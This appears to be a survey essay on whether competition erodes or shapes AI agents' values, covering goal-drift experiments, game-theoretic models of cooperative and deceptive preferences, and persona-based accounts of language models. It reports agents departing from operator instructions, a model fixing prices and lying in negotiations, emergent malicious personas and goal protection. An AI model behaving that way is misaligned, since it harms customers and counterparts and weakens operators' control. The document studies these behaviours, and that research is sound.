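If agents can compete equally well whatever they value, values *decouple* from competition, meaning that competition continues but no longer affects which values prevail. The argument for decoupling is that a sophisticated agent can foresee that pursuing its values now would weaken it later. It can then adopt a more competitive agent's strategy and use what it gains to pursue its values once doing so is safe.

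The main reply is that the agent must also spend effort making sure its future versions and successors still share its values. An agent willing to let any successor of its own hold power, whatever its values, can skip most of these checks. If checking adds 10 percent to the time needed to produce each new version, the careless agent produces eleven versions in the time the careful one produces ten. Selection then favours indifference about what one's successors value, even if no other value has an advantage. This effect is limited, because agents that reproduce themselves faithfully leave more descendants like themselves. The likely result is an intermediate degree of stability that depends on the environment.

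Programs do not age, and anyone with access can copy them exactly and inspect the copies, which seems to make their goals easy to preserve. But competition rewards improved successors, which are not exact copies. If each redesign has a 99 percent chance of preserving a goal, the goal has only about an even chance of surviving 69 redesigns. It is also doubtful that stricter control over goals is always an advantage. The human societies that try much harder than others to keep their members' values fixed are not the most powerful ones.

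Another argument for decoupling is that future systems might keep their goals in a separate component that stays the same while the rest of the system improves. Developers do not build current language models this way. Even if they did, a component that refers to "customers" or "honesty" would depend on the rest of the system to work out what those words apply to, so its effect could change while its contents stayed the same.

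Some people appeal instead to the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If it is true, highly competitive agents with good goals are possible. But the thesis doesn't imply that such agents are as likely to arise as others, or that they would pass on their goals as easily.

The disagreement depends heavily on how many resources an advanced agent would need to check its successors, which nobody has measured. Foresight should be enough to preserve most values if checking takes almost no resources, but if it takes a lot, competition can erode values even among agents that would all prefer to keep them.

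### What present models lack

An agent can keep its goals in the way Omohundro describes only if it foresees a change to them, can prevent that change, and can withstand the disadvantages of keeping them. Current models mostly fail all three conditions.

A model is not automatically told when its weights are updated, and it cannot compare its dispositions before and after. It also predicts its own behaviour poorly, as the experiments on models' self-descriptions showed. Within a conversation it can reread its instructions, but it may still mistake a gradual change for a series of sensible responses to events.

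Even a model that foresaw an update could do little about it. The developer chooses the training data and the rewards, and can restore an old version or retire the model. The model can influence this process only through its behaviour. An operator can likewise rewrite an agent's instructions between conversations.

How much an agent loses by holding values is harder to assess, because it depends on the job. But most agents do not own what they earn, so they cannot save it and spend it on their values later. If an agent describes a product dishonestly to win a sale, the operator gets another sale and the agent gets, at most, a longer period in service.

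Developers meet the first two conditions much better than their models do, since they can test an update and reject it. So for now, whether a model keeps its values under competition depends mostly on whether its developer wants to preserve them and can afford to.

### Experiments on goal drift

Researchers have tested whether an agent sticks to a goal set by its instructions, which is a more modest kind of stability. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each model's *system prompt*, the standing instructions from its operator, set its goal as either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. No stock served both goals. Over the simulated quarters, the models received news and emails containing arguments for the other goal, but no orders to adopt it.

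The researchers measured drift as the share of its available money that a model put into the right stocks without pressure, minus the share it put there under pressure. A fall from 80 to 60 percent scores 0.2. When the prompt simply stated the goal, models told to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and models told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. The two models generally considered more capable, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most from the profit goal, with scores above 0.9. When the prompt also told them to pursue only that goal and ignore the other, drift nearly disappeared. Their earlier behaviour may therefore have been a reasonable reading of a vague instruction, since a fund manager would normally consider what stakeholders want.

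Another part of the experiment comes closer to testing whether a change lasts once its cause has gone. The models had to pursue profits temporarily, so that they could reduce emissions later, and then switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched back almost perfectly even after 64. In 240 runs it never bought the wrong stocks, though it sometimes failed to sell a few old ones. The other models also tended to fail more by keeping old stocks than by buying new ones.

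Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. Filling the temporary phase with one long meaningless message produced much less drift, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. When they replaced the model's past replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of replies. This suggests that models continue whatever pattern they see in their past replies, although most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant. If the explanation is right, a model can keep acting on a temporary goal without having come to value it.

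*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the investment test with newer models and a more explicit prompt. Over 30 quarters of pressure, every model except the older GPT-4o mini showed essentially no drift. The researchers then gave each model the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had it manage the fund for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. Models that reason at length before acting resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini did so consistently. When GPT-4o mini had run the temporary phase for 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to zero drift within the ten quarters. Many of the others recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the old stocks.

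An agent that was protecting its goal would have treated its predecessor's portfolio as a mistake to correct. Several of these models seem to have held steady under pressure partly because their own record contained no mistakes to continue. In a related test from the same study, the researchers let a model pursue profits for 15 quarters and then changed its system prompt to tell it to minimise emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before acting usually switched, so the standard version may also have been following its own precedent rather than staying loyal to a goal.

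The results also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the prompt told the models to put insured patients first, while messages and patients' deaths pushed them to put the sickest first. Most newer models again followed the prompt. When they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, only Qwen3-235B continued to drift noticeably. Menon and colleagues think sorting a queue may be easier than managing a portfolio. They ran only five simulations per condition, compared with ten in the investment test.

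All of these goals came from prompts, so a model that drops one may be acting on values it acquired in training. Arike and colleagues cite research in which models sometimes acted to prevent changes to their values. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues tested directly whether trained values matter in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026). They gave three coding agents 12 programming tasks in a row, with a standing instruction that favoured one value over another, such as the usefulness of data over privacy. In some runs, comments in the code argued for the other value. The researchers ran each version ten times and checked the code the agents wrote.

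When GPT-5 mini was told to leave user data unanonymised, it almost never broke the instruction if the code contained no comments in favour of privacy, but it did so nearly every time if the code contained them. When the instruction favoured privacy and the comments favoured usefulness, it hardly ever broke the instruction. Claude Haiku 4.5 also drifted towards privacy but not away from it, while Grok Code Fast 1's clearest drift was away from privacy. In another test, GPT-5 mini was told to favour speed over security, and by the ninth task it was violating the instruction in all ten runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be as low as about 74 percent.

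The results for GPT-5 mini and Haiku fit the view that agents keep their goals better than the word "drift" suggests. The agents abandoned an operator's instruction, but they moved towards values that their training had probably already given them, and seldom away from those values. Their beliefs may also have changed. One comment claimed that outside auditors had found a critical breach of European privacy law, and an agent that believed this might stop following the instruction without valuing privacy any more than before. A run in which the agent learned that the claim was false would help distinguish these explanations.

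## The view that interaction can favour cooperative preferences

Omohundro's vengeful agent came out ahead only because a would-be thief could see that it was vengeful and left it alone. People who hope that interaction will favour cooperative preferences rely on the same mechanism. If vengefulness can benefit an agent by changing what others do, perhaps honesty or concern for a partner can too. Economists have studied this mechanism for more than thirty years and can say fairly precisely when it works. It depends on the game, what the players can see of each other, and who meets whom.

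### Preferences that change what others do

The work began with a 1992 paper by Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari, and Güth later named the method the *indirect evolutionary approach*. In the short run, preferences are fixed, and agents do what suits their preferences given what others do. Their choices produce material payoffs, which determine which preferences spread in the long run. As *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) points out, a preference that differs from material payoff directly lowers its holder's material payoff, because the holder passes up profitable actions. But it may also change how an opponent reacts, and the gain from that change can exceed the loss.

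Take two sellers who each decide how much to sell. Call the amounts x1 and x2, and suppose that the price is 12 minus the total and that selling costs nothing. The first seller's profit is

x1(12 − x1 − x2)

When the second seller sells x2, the first earns most by selling half of what is left of the 12, or (12 − x2)/2. If both seek only profit, each sells 4 and earns 16.

Now suppose the first seller also values sales for their own sake, at 3 per unit, and the second can see this. The first now maximises x1(12 − x1 − x2) + 3x1, so its best choice rises to (15 − x2)/2. The second expects it to sell more and cuts back. They end up selling 6 and 3 units, and the first makes a profit of 18 while the second makes 9, even though only the second cares solely about profit.

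A seller that cared only about profit could not have achieved this just by announcing that it would sell 6. If its rival responded by selling 3, the seller would earn more by selling 4.5 instead. A rival that foresaw this would not cut back. The taste for sales makes the threat believable because the seller really does prefer to sell 6. But if the rival can't see the taste, it stays at 4. The first seller then chooses 5.5 and earns only 13.75, less than if it had cared about profit alone.

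The advantage also disappears if the rival can acquire a taste of its own. Against a pure profit-seeker, the most profitable strength for a visible taste is 3 per unit. When both sellers can have one, each ends up with a taste of 2.4 per unit, the level at which neither could earn more by changing its own taste. Both then sell 4.8 units and earn 11.52.

| Tastes of the two sellers | Amounts sold | Profits |
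|---|---|---|
| Neither values sales | 4 and 4 | 16 and 16 |
| First values sales at 3, visibly | 6 and 3 | 18 and 9 |
| First values sales at 3, secretly | 5.5 and 4 | 13.75 and 10 |
| Both visibly value sales at 2.4 | 4.8 and 4.8 | 11.52 and 11.52 |

This rivalry rewards aggression and leaves both sellers poorer. A spiteful seller, one that cared only about its own profit minus its rival's, would also sell 6 against a profit-seeker.

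The same taste has the opposite effect when the agents' efforts help each other. Suppose two agents work on a joint project, and the first one's payoff from effort x1 is

x1(6 + x2 − x1)

If both care only about their own payoff, each chooses an effort of 6 and earns 36. If the first visibly values effort at an extra 3 per unit, it chooses 8, and the second responds by raising its effort to 7. The first then earns 40 and the second 49. The taste again helps the first only if the second can see it. If it is hidden, the second stays at 6, and the first chooses 7.5 and earns 33.75. If both can adopt such tastes, each ends up valuing effort at an extra 6 per unit and earns 72, twice what it earned without them.

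Here the agent chooses as if it cared about its partner. An agent that valued each point its partner received at three sevenths of a point of its own would also choose 8. So when one agent's effort encourages the other's, a visible concern for a partner can benefit the agent that has it, even if kindness itself is not rewarded. In the rivalry, the same concern would lower the agent's profit from 16 to about 12.4, because the agent would cut back to about 2.7 and its rival would expand to about 4.7.

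An agent that takes one preference into many situations needs that preference to do well on average. *Smart Transformations* (2015) therefore examines which ways of valuing payoffs succeed across a class of games instead of in one. If an agent spends half its time in each of the two games above, always against partners that care only about their own payoff, visible concern for the other side earns it 26.2 on average, compared with 26 for pure self-interest and 20.3 for caring only about its lead. The advantage of concern over self-interest is tiny and would disappear if the rivalry had higher stakes.

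These comparisons also assume a large population. In the joint project, the generous agent earns 40 and its partner 49, yet the generous type is still above average if hundreds of other pairs earn 36 each. But if an operator runs only these two agents and keeps the higher scorer, it discards the one that made both better off. In the rivalry, an agent with a taste for sales wins such a contest by 13.75 to 10 even if that taste is hidden, although the taste lowers both agents' profits. Economists have long known that small populations can favour spite for this reason. Which preferences are selected may therefore depend a good deal on whether operators compare an agent with its direct opponent or with the whole field.

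### When others can see preferences

*What to Maximize If You Must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) proved that examples like these are typical. In almost every game, and for almost every family of *distortions* (gaps between what an agent aims at and its material payoff), some amount of distortion benefits the agent that has it. No process in which types with higher payoffs grow faster will then eliminate the distortion, so the population does not end up consisting only of payoff-maximisers. The theorem does not specify the direction of the distortion, so it covers the aggressive seller as well as the generous partner.

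Heifetz and colleagues also showed that pure payoff-maximising need not prevail when others observe preferences imperfectly. In the rivalry, suppose the rival sees the seller's taste one time in ten, and the seller knows when it has been seen. A seller that values sales at 3 then loses about 1.8 a round on average, while one that values them at 0.25 still gains about 0.02. The smaller taste moves the seller only slightly away from its most profitable choice, so the profit it gives up is less than what it gains from the rival's reaction. But the gain is tiny, and agents whose preferences are nearly hidden should behave almost as if they were selfish.

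Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007) reached a more hopeful conclusion about visible preferences. They studied a large population whose members meet at random and whose newcomers can have any preferences. According to Wang and Wu's summary in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023), only efficient outcomes, which maximise the players' total material payoff, can survive if preferences are perfectly visible, and self-interested behaviour is robust if they are completely hidden. Similar results hold when preferences are almost perfectly visible or almost completely hidden.

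That seems to contradict the rivalry, where visible tastes reduced both sellers' earnings from 16 to 11.52, although each could have earned 18 by selling 3. The results differ because the sellers in the rivalry could adopt only one kind of preference, a fixed bonus for every unit sold. Suppose instead that a new type of seller enters a population in which everybody values each unit sold at a bonus of 2.4. When a newcomer meets an incumbent, both sell 4.8 and earn 11.52, just as two incumbents do. When two newcomers meet, they recognise each other, sell 3 each and earn 18. However rare the newcomers are, they earn more on average than the incumbents, so they spread.

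A seller could act this way with preferences as simple as indifference among all outcomes, since any choice would suit it. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018) attributes the general result to this kind of *secret handshake*, which destabilises any outcome that wastes payoff. However, the result mainly rules out lasting inefficiency, and only if every possible preference eventually appears and others can see it. AI developers produce a narrower range of agents, so aggressive sellers might persist for a long time because nobody has built the type that would displace them.

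An outcome that is efficient for the players can also be bad for everyone else. When the two sellers learn to sell 3 each, the price rises from 4 to 6 and their customers get fewer goods. Competition authorities would call this collusion. The aggressive sellers did badly for themselves but charged only 2.4. A cooperative preference between AI agents is therefore good for people mainly when it extends to them, or when the gains don't come at their expense.

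### Morality under hidden preferences

If preferences are hidden, they can't influence anybody, and the argument so far gives no reason to expect anything except self-interest. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, found another route, which depends on who meets whom. They describe an agent, *homo moralis*, that gives some weight to its own payoff and some to what would happen if the other player acted as it does. If it chooses x while the other chooses y, its utility is

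U = (1 − κ) · π(x, y) + κ · π(x, x)

Here π is the material payoff and κ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on morality. An agent with κ = 0 is selfish, while one with κ = 1 does whatever would be best if everyone did the same, which is close to Kant's idea of acting only on rules one could want everybody to follow. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) extends the definition to many players by having the agent imagine that each other player switches to the agent's strategy with probability κ.

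In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose the other player cooperates. Cooperating is worth 3 to *homo moralis* whatever its κ, because the actual and the imagined outcome are the same. Defecting is worth

5(1 − κ) + 1 · κ = 5 − 4κ

Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting 5 − 4κ, so cooperating is at least as good once κ reaches one half. Mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium, even in a single round between strangers. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 3κ and defecting 1, so cooperating is better once κ exceeds one third. *Homo moralis* therefore cooperates whatever the other player does when κ is above one half. An agent that values its partner's payoff directly needs to give that payoff a weight of two thirds to do the same.

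Alger and Weibull then found that if payoffs decide which preferences spread, κ settles at the level of *assortment*, the degree to which agents of the same type meet each other more often than by chance. Assortment is the probability that an agent of some type meets its own type, minus the probability that other agents meet that type. Suppose 40 percent of agents are of type A. If they meet A 70 percent of the time and everybody else meets A 20 percent of the time, assortment is 0.5. If pairs form at random, both probabilities equal A's share of the population, so assortment is zero however common A is.

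The result can be explained by considering a few defectors in a population of cooperators. If σ is the level of assortment, a defector meets another defector with probability σ and a cooperator otherwise, so it earns 5(1 − σ) + σ, or 5 − 4σ, on average. The cooperators earn about 3, so defection spreads if σ is below one half and dies out if it is above. The defector's payoff is the same expression as before, with σ in place of κ. *Homo moralis* imagines being copied, and under assortment a type does meet copies of itself. An agent with κ equal to σ therefore chooses what would do best for its type.

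However, *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) points out that random matching gives a κ of zero, which is ordinary selfishness. Moral preferences that others cannot observe therefore need assortment, and the model takes the level of assortment as given.

### Deception and the choice of partners

Where preferences are visible, the obvious way to exploit cooperators is to fake a preference for cooperation, collect the benefits and defect. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) models the ability to deceive as evolving alongside preferences. Each agent has a level of sophistication, and higher levels reduce its fitness more. When two agents meet, the more sophisticated one may deceive the other. If it succeeds, it sees the other's preferences and can make the other believe anything about what it will do. If it fails, or if both have the same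 level, they see each other's preferences.

Heller and Mohlin proved that in typical games only efficient play can be stable, even if deception costs little. If there is a way to punish those who depart from efficient play, it is stable if and only if the gain from departing is smaller than the *effective cost of deception*. This is the lowest ratio, across all levels of sophistication, of a level's cost to its chance of fooling the least sophisticated agents. In our prisoner's dilemma, the gain from defecting on a cooperator is 5 − 3 = 2. If the ability to deceive costs 1 a round and works 40% of the time, its effective cost is 2.5, so cooperation is stable. If it works 80% of the time, its effective cost is 1.25, so deceivers can invade.

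With those payoffs, no population in this model is stable when deception takes little effort, not even a selfish one, because selfish agents remain vulnerable to agents that recognise each other and cooperate. But the model makes honesty easier to sustain by assuming that two equally sophisticated agents always see each other's preferences. Heller and Mohlin stress that the results depend heavily on what agents observe when neither is deceiving the other.

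Agents may also be able to leave a bad partner. Wang and Wu let preferences affect whom an agent pairs with as well as how it plays. They call an outcome stable if no agent wants to change its play while its partner's stays the same, and no two agents would both rather leave their partners for each other. They then compare what agents with different preferences earn.

Purely selfish agents can lose under these conditions because pairs of them may get stuck in wasteful play. Agents that care only about the total payoff can lose too. Suppose a job gives a payoff of 4 to the agent that leads and 2 to the agent that assists, but both get low payoffs if both try to lead. An agent that cares only about the total will assist a partner that insists on leading, and it has no reason to leave, since the total of 6 is the highest it can get. Its partner gets twice as much, so the partner's type spreads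 under selection. Wang and Wu show that fixed compromises fail too, because for any fixed weight on a partner's payoff, there is some game in which an agent with that weight does worse than a competitor.

Two other kinds of preference do at least as well as any competitor in every game the paper considers, if agents can see each other's types. An agent with the first kind, *morally constrained selfish*, wants the total payoff to be as large as possible and, among the ways of achieving that, prefers those that give it the most. In the example, it would leave a partner that always leads and find another of its own type, and the two could take turns and average 3 each. No pair can make more than 6, so no other type can average more than 3. An agent with the second kind, *parochial efficient*, also wants the largest total but gets satisfaction only from dealing with its own type, so it seeks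 out others of that type and any unequal split stays among them.

In this model, the parochial kind of cooperative preference is the only one that keeps its advantage when types are hidden. A morally constrained agent may stay with a bad partner because the next one might be an impostor who will treat it worse. A parochial agent places no value on dealings with outsiders, so it has nothing to lose by trying a new partner.

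### From cooperation to recognisable values

Beren Millidge applied this kind of reasoning to a future with very many competing AI systems in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the transcript of a talk he gave in December 2025. He was responding to the fear that competition would eliminate every value except the pursuit of resources. Millidge pointed out that human values came from fierce competition. Groups whose members cooperate beat individuals who fight each other, so affection and friendship help people compete, and anger helps them punish those who break agreements. Societies then turned these drives into teachable ideas such as justice and honour. He thinks a society of AIs might develop something similar, and notes that language models already understand the human versions well from their training text.

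Millidge lists conditions under which interaction would favour cooperative preferences. The agents need to have roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them, and to gain from dealing with each other. They must also be able to communicate, remember how others behaved, and police cheating. His most unusual condition is that agents must not be able to calculate too well. He sees a rule such as "do not steal" as a shortcut that saves working out the consequences each time. An agent able to work out exactly when theft would benefit it might cooperate nearly all the time without valuing the rule itself.

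Readers of *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, a copy of the talk on a discussion forum, challenged that last step. One argued that such a shortcut is fragile even in agents of modest ability. People drop habits as soon as the habits stop serving them, the reader said, and an agent that cooperates out of habit would turn on its allies once it noticed that it could gain by doing so. In this reader's view, only an agent that values friendship for its own sake has anything worth calling friendship. The disagreement is partly about behaviour, so it would help to see whether such agents keep cooperating when memory and reputation no longer matter.

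Another reader saw no reason to expect that the machines' coalitions would include humans, and compared them to companies, which have reputations and keep agreements but which nobody values for their own sake. A third pointed to how humans have treated other species. Millidge agreed with much of this, writing that competition can produce goodness but does not always, and that cooperation among AIs need not involve people. The condition of equal power matters most here. In these models, an agent benefits from caring about a partner because the partner can respond to how it is treated, by working harder or by going elsewhere. The agent has no such reason to care about someone who can do neither.

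### Which of the conditions AI agents meet

AI systems could in principle be far easier to read than people. Millidge imagines AIs that inspect each other's source code and internal states, which might make deception almost impossible. Present agents are a long way from this, since outsiders can rarely see a model's weights or identify a goal in them. But outsiders who know which model an agent runs on, and can get access to it, can test the same model in thousands of invented deals and see what it does, which they can't do with a person.

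What they learn may not apply to the agent they face, because its operator has given it instructions they can't see. The investment-fund experiments showed how much a more explicit prompt can change what a model does. To make a preference visible as these theorems require, an operator would have to disclose the agent's model, instructions and notes, and prove that it has not swapped them since. An operator that can prove this much might not need the agent to have any particular preference, because it could commit the agent to a fixed rule, such as always selling 6, and get the same reaction from the rival. The agent's effective preference would then have to be tested in another setting.

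Past behaviour is easier to check, though a short record is weak evidence. An agent that cheats in one deal out of twenty has about a 36 percent chance of a clean record after twenty deals, and still about 5 percent after sixty. It could do better by cheating only when the most is at stake. Records also lose their value if an operator can open a new account under another name. They work best where a marketplace keeps them for a long time and makes it hard to start again with a new account.

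Copies of one model create assortment only if they deal with each other more often than they would by chance. If 60 percent of all agents ran on one model and met others at random, that model's assortment would be zero. Assortment is higher when a company builds a whole team of agents on the same model, because the copies then deal mainly with each other. It is probably lower in an open market, where a buyer's agent and a seller's agent may come from different developers. Copies must also behave alike to count as the same type, so two copies are different types if one operator tells its copy to drive a hard bargain and another tells its copy to be fair.

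Copies make *homo moralis* more reasonable in another way. *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024) observes that its moral concern has a similar mathematical effect to a false belief that one's own action affects the opponent's. When two copies of a model have the same instructions and information, their choices really are linked, though neither causes the other. If an agent could be sure that its copy would choose as it does, the prisoner's dilemma would have only two possible outcomes, 3 each or 1 each, and even a selfish agent that reasoned from this link would cooperate. It would do so because of what it believes about its partner, not because its preferences had changed. The same reasoning could also lead two copies that work for competing sellers to keep prices high.

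Whether selection favours cooperative preferences also depends on whether it acts on groups or individuals. If a developer keeps the model whose copies earn most in total, a model whose copies help each other has an advantage. If operators rank individual agents against their teammates and retire the lowest, a generous copy can lose for the same reason as the generous partner who earned 40 to the other's 49. Developers can change these arrangements much more easily than a human society can change who meets whom. Studies of language models trained in social dilemmas give some idea of the effects of such changes.

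The hopeful models fit AI agents worst on imitation, because a language model can describe itself as fair and trustworthy with almost no effort. Its description may be a poor guide to its choices even when nobody intends to deceive. Suppose pretending to be cooperative lowers an agent's payoff by 0.1 a round and works only one time in ten. The effective cost of pretending, in Heller and Mohlin's sense, is then 1, which is less than the gain of 2 from defecting on a cooperator. Pretending can therefore be worth trying even if it nearly always fails, provided the agent cooperates whenever somebody sees through it and suffers no further penalty. That calculation would change if the agent lost a deposit when caught, or if it had to give a signal that is easy for cooperative agents to produce but hard for others, such as a long record of not cheating when cheating would have been profitable.

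## The view that language models change roles, not preferences

A language model can easily describe itself as trustworthy because its initial training taught it to produce text that fits the preceding text. Some researchers think this also explains most of what happens when language models compete or socialise. On their view, a model placed among rivals writes what a rival would write, and a model placed among resentful colleagues joins in the complaining. They hold that the earlier behaviour returns in a new conversation without those cues, because the model took on a persona temporarily and its underlying dispositions did not change.

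### How a model comes to play a part

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set out this account at length in *The persona selection model* (2026). The idea appeared earlier in the 2022 essay *Simulators*, in which a writer known as janus distinguished the program that produces a text from the characters who appear in it. *LLMs roleplay characters*, an introduction to the subject, also recommends *the void* by nostalgebraist.

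It is hard to continue a story without representing what its characters believe and want, so a model learns to represent many real and fictional people during pretraining. One Claude model at this stage continued a story about a woman who hopes a former colleague will recommend her for a job. In the model's ending, the colleague gives her a lukewarm reference because he wants the job himself. The model wrote a convincing rival without having any stake in the job.

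Developers then train the model on conversations in which a character called the Assistant answers a user. Anthropic treats each training example as evidence about what the Assistant is like. Each example makes characters that would have given the desired answer more probable and other characters less probable. This leaves a range of possible Assistants, which the text of each conversation narrows further.

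Invented numbers show how quickly that can happen. Suppose training leaves a 99 percent chance that the Assistant is an honest seller and a 1 percent chance that it is a ruthless one. By Bayes' rule, new text changes the odds as follows:

new odds of ruthless = old odds × P(text | ruthless) / P(text | honest)

Suppose the chance that a story is about a ruthless seller starts at 1 percent, and each message from a rival is ten times as likely in such a story as in any other. Two messages raise the chance to about 50 percent, and a third raises it to 91 percent. The chance returns to 1 percent at the start of the next conversation.

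Some of the best evidence for this view comes from training with unexpectedly broad effects. Researchers trained models to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests, and the models began to express a desire to harm humans in unrelated conversations. When the requests asked for insecure code, the broader change did not appear, although the code was the same. This makes sense if the model is learning what kind of character to play, since someone who sabotages code unasked is probably malicious, while someone who writes insecure code on request is only following instructions.

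Researchers also found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that grew stronger after training of this kind and responded to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary documents. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes similar patterns that control character traits. Training can strengthen these patterns, and so can instructions and examples in a conversation. Conversation alone can have a large effect. In one study that Anthropic cites, emotional conversations moved models' internal activity away from the region associated with the Assistant, and the models behaved less like an assistant.

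Some behaviour in competition fits this view without proving it. Claude Opus 4.6, told to maximise the profits of a simulated business, fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. It may have been playing a ruthless business owner because the instructions suited that role, or it may have been pursuing its assigned goal by whatever means worked. Anthropic uses the case to ask whether such goal-seeking comes from the persona or from somewhere else in the model, and leaves the question open.

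### Whether models have preferences that could change

The claim that a model's dispositions stay the same assumes that it has some. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this with 500 written outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 percent. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, usually ten times per question, and swapped the order of the options. They then fitted a model in which each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and in which the chance of choosing x over y is

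P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ converts the gap between the two averages, relative to the noise, into a probability. If the gap is 1 and each outcome has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 percent of the time.

Random choices would be circular in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models' choices were circular in fewer than 1 percent. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models'. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 percent of the time. Larger models also ranked a future reversal of one of their preferences lower when the preference was strong. We would expect this from Omohundro's argument about goal protection, but ranking a change low on a questionnaire is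 very different from resisting it.

These are stated values, since nothing happened to the models as a result of their answers. They may also belong to a character the model is playing. The same researchers told a Llama model to answer as various American politicians. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. The same weights can therefore produce very different rankings, so finding one coherent ranking doesn't show that the model has no others.

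To check whether the utilities stayed stable under changes that should not matter, Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into other languages, reworded them, relabelled the options and placed the questions after long software logs. The rankings of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini barely changed, but a software log is unlikely to make a model write as somebody else.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video-blog script, or with no writing task. In one experiment, the models compared countries on traits such as having "better vibes" or being more democratic. For one large Llama model, changing the task made a significant difference in 37 percent of comparisons. Rewording the question did so in 10 percent, and changing how randomly the model picks its words did so in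 5 percent.

The other experiment repeated Mazeika and colleagues' test on a smaller scale, with 50 outcomes. The overall ranking hardly depended on the task (the average rank correlation was 0.96), but 61 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another also varied. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest of the five rates was 2.47 times the lowest. That comparison exaggerates the effect, because noise alone would separate the highest of five estimates from the lowest. The rates for two tasks typically differed by a factor of about 1.55.

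Trhlik and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the models' preferences changed or only their guesses about what the user expected. The problem is obvious in the video-blog script, where the model writes words for the user to say. The size of the effect also differs between models. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), changing the scenario around a choice between a short-term and a long-term option shifted some of the 30 models tested by more than 20 percentage points and barely affected others.

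A model can also be inconsistent when the task stays the same. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven models with public weights to choose between two jokes, or between people whom a runaway car might kill. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Random noise around a single ranking could not explain how often such patterns occurred. A mixture of several rankings, with one drawn at random for each answer, often predicted the choices better.

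A model that takes on a somewhat different character each time would produce this result. But Chawla and colleagues also found several rankings when they asked models which of two cities had more people, where values should not matter. One model's answers fitted about five rankings of cities. Another model's answers fitted a single ranking for the moral dilemmas and about three for the jokes. The mixture of rankings may therefore reflect different ways of guessing as much as different characters.

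A stable choice need not express a value either. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examined questions with no right answer, such as what to name a child. Models had strong, reproducible preferences about some superficial features of the options, including length, alphabetical order and sound.

Models thus seem to have some broad rankings, such as preferring saved lives to money and money to debt, that are stable enough for it to make sense to ask whether competition changes them. Their finer trade-offs vary with the task even when no rival is present. A study that compares an agent in a sales contest with the same model answering a bare questionnaire would therefore probably find a difference even if rivalry had no effect. It should instead compare the contest with the same sales job without the rival.

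### Preferences inferred from games

Economic games are another way to infer preferences, because the payoffs show what an agent gives up with each choice. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) had models play three games. One was a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move. In the trust game, one player can send money to a second player, the amount sent grows, and the second player decides whether to return some of it. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split, and if the other rejects it, both get almost nothing.

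The researchers also asked the models what they expected the other player to do, because the same move can come from different preferences. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the second player always defects after a defection and cooperates after cooperation with probability *q*. The first player then earns 3*q* on average by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so even a selfish first player should cooperate when *q* is above one third. The second player's move is better evidence of its preferences, because once the first player has cooperated, the second gives up 2 points by cooperating too and, in a single round, gets nothing in return.

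GPT-4o cooperated more than people usually do and responded little to changes in the payoffs, while o3-mini, a model that reasons before answering, came closer to maximising its own payoff. GPT-4o's behaviour suggests that it was playing a role more than acting on a fixed concern for the other player. An agent that valued each of its partner's points at half of one of its own would stop cooperating once cooperating meant giving up more than half a point for each point its partner gained, whereas an agent playing a "cooperative" character might ignore the payoffs. Lu and colleagues also cite earlier work by Horton, who changed GPT-3's choices by instructing it to adopt different political personas.

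### Training a chosen preference into a model

Lu and colleagues then tried to give GPT-4o particular preferences. They worked out the best move in various games for a selfish agent and for *homo moralis*, which gives some weight to what would happen if everyone acted as it does. They trained one copy of the model on each set of moves and tested both copies outside the games.

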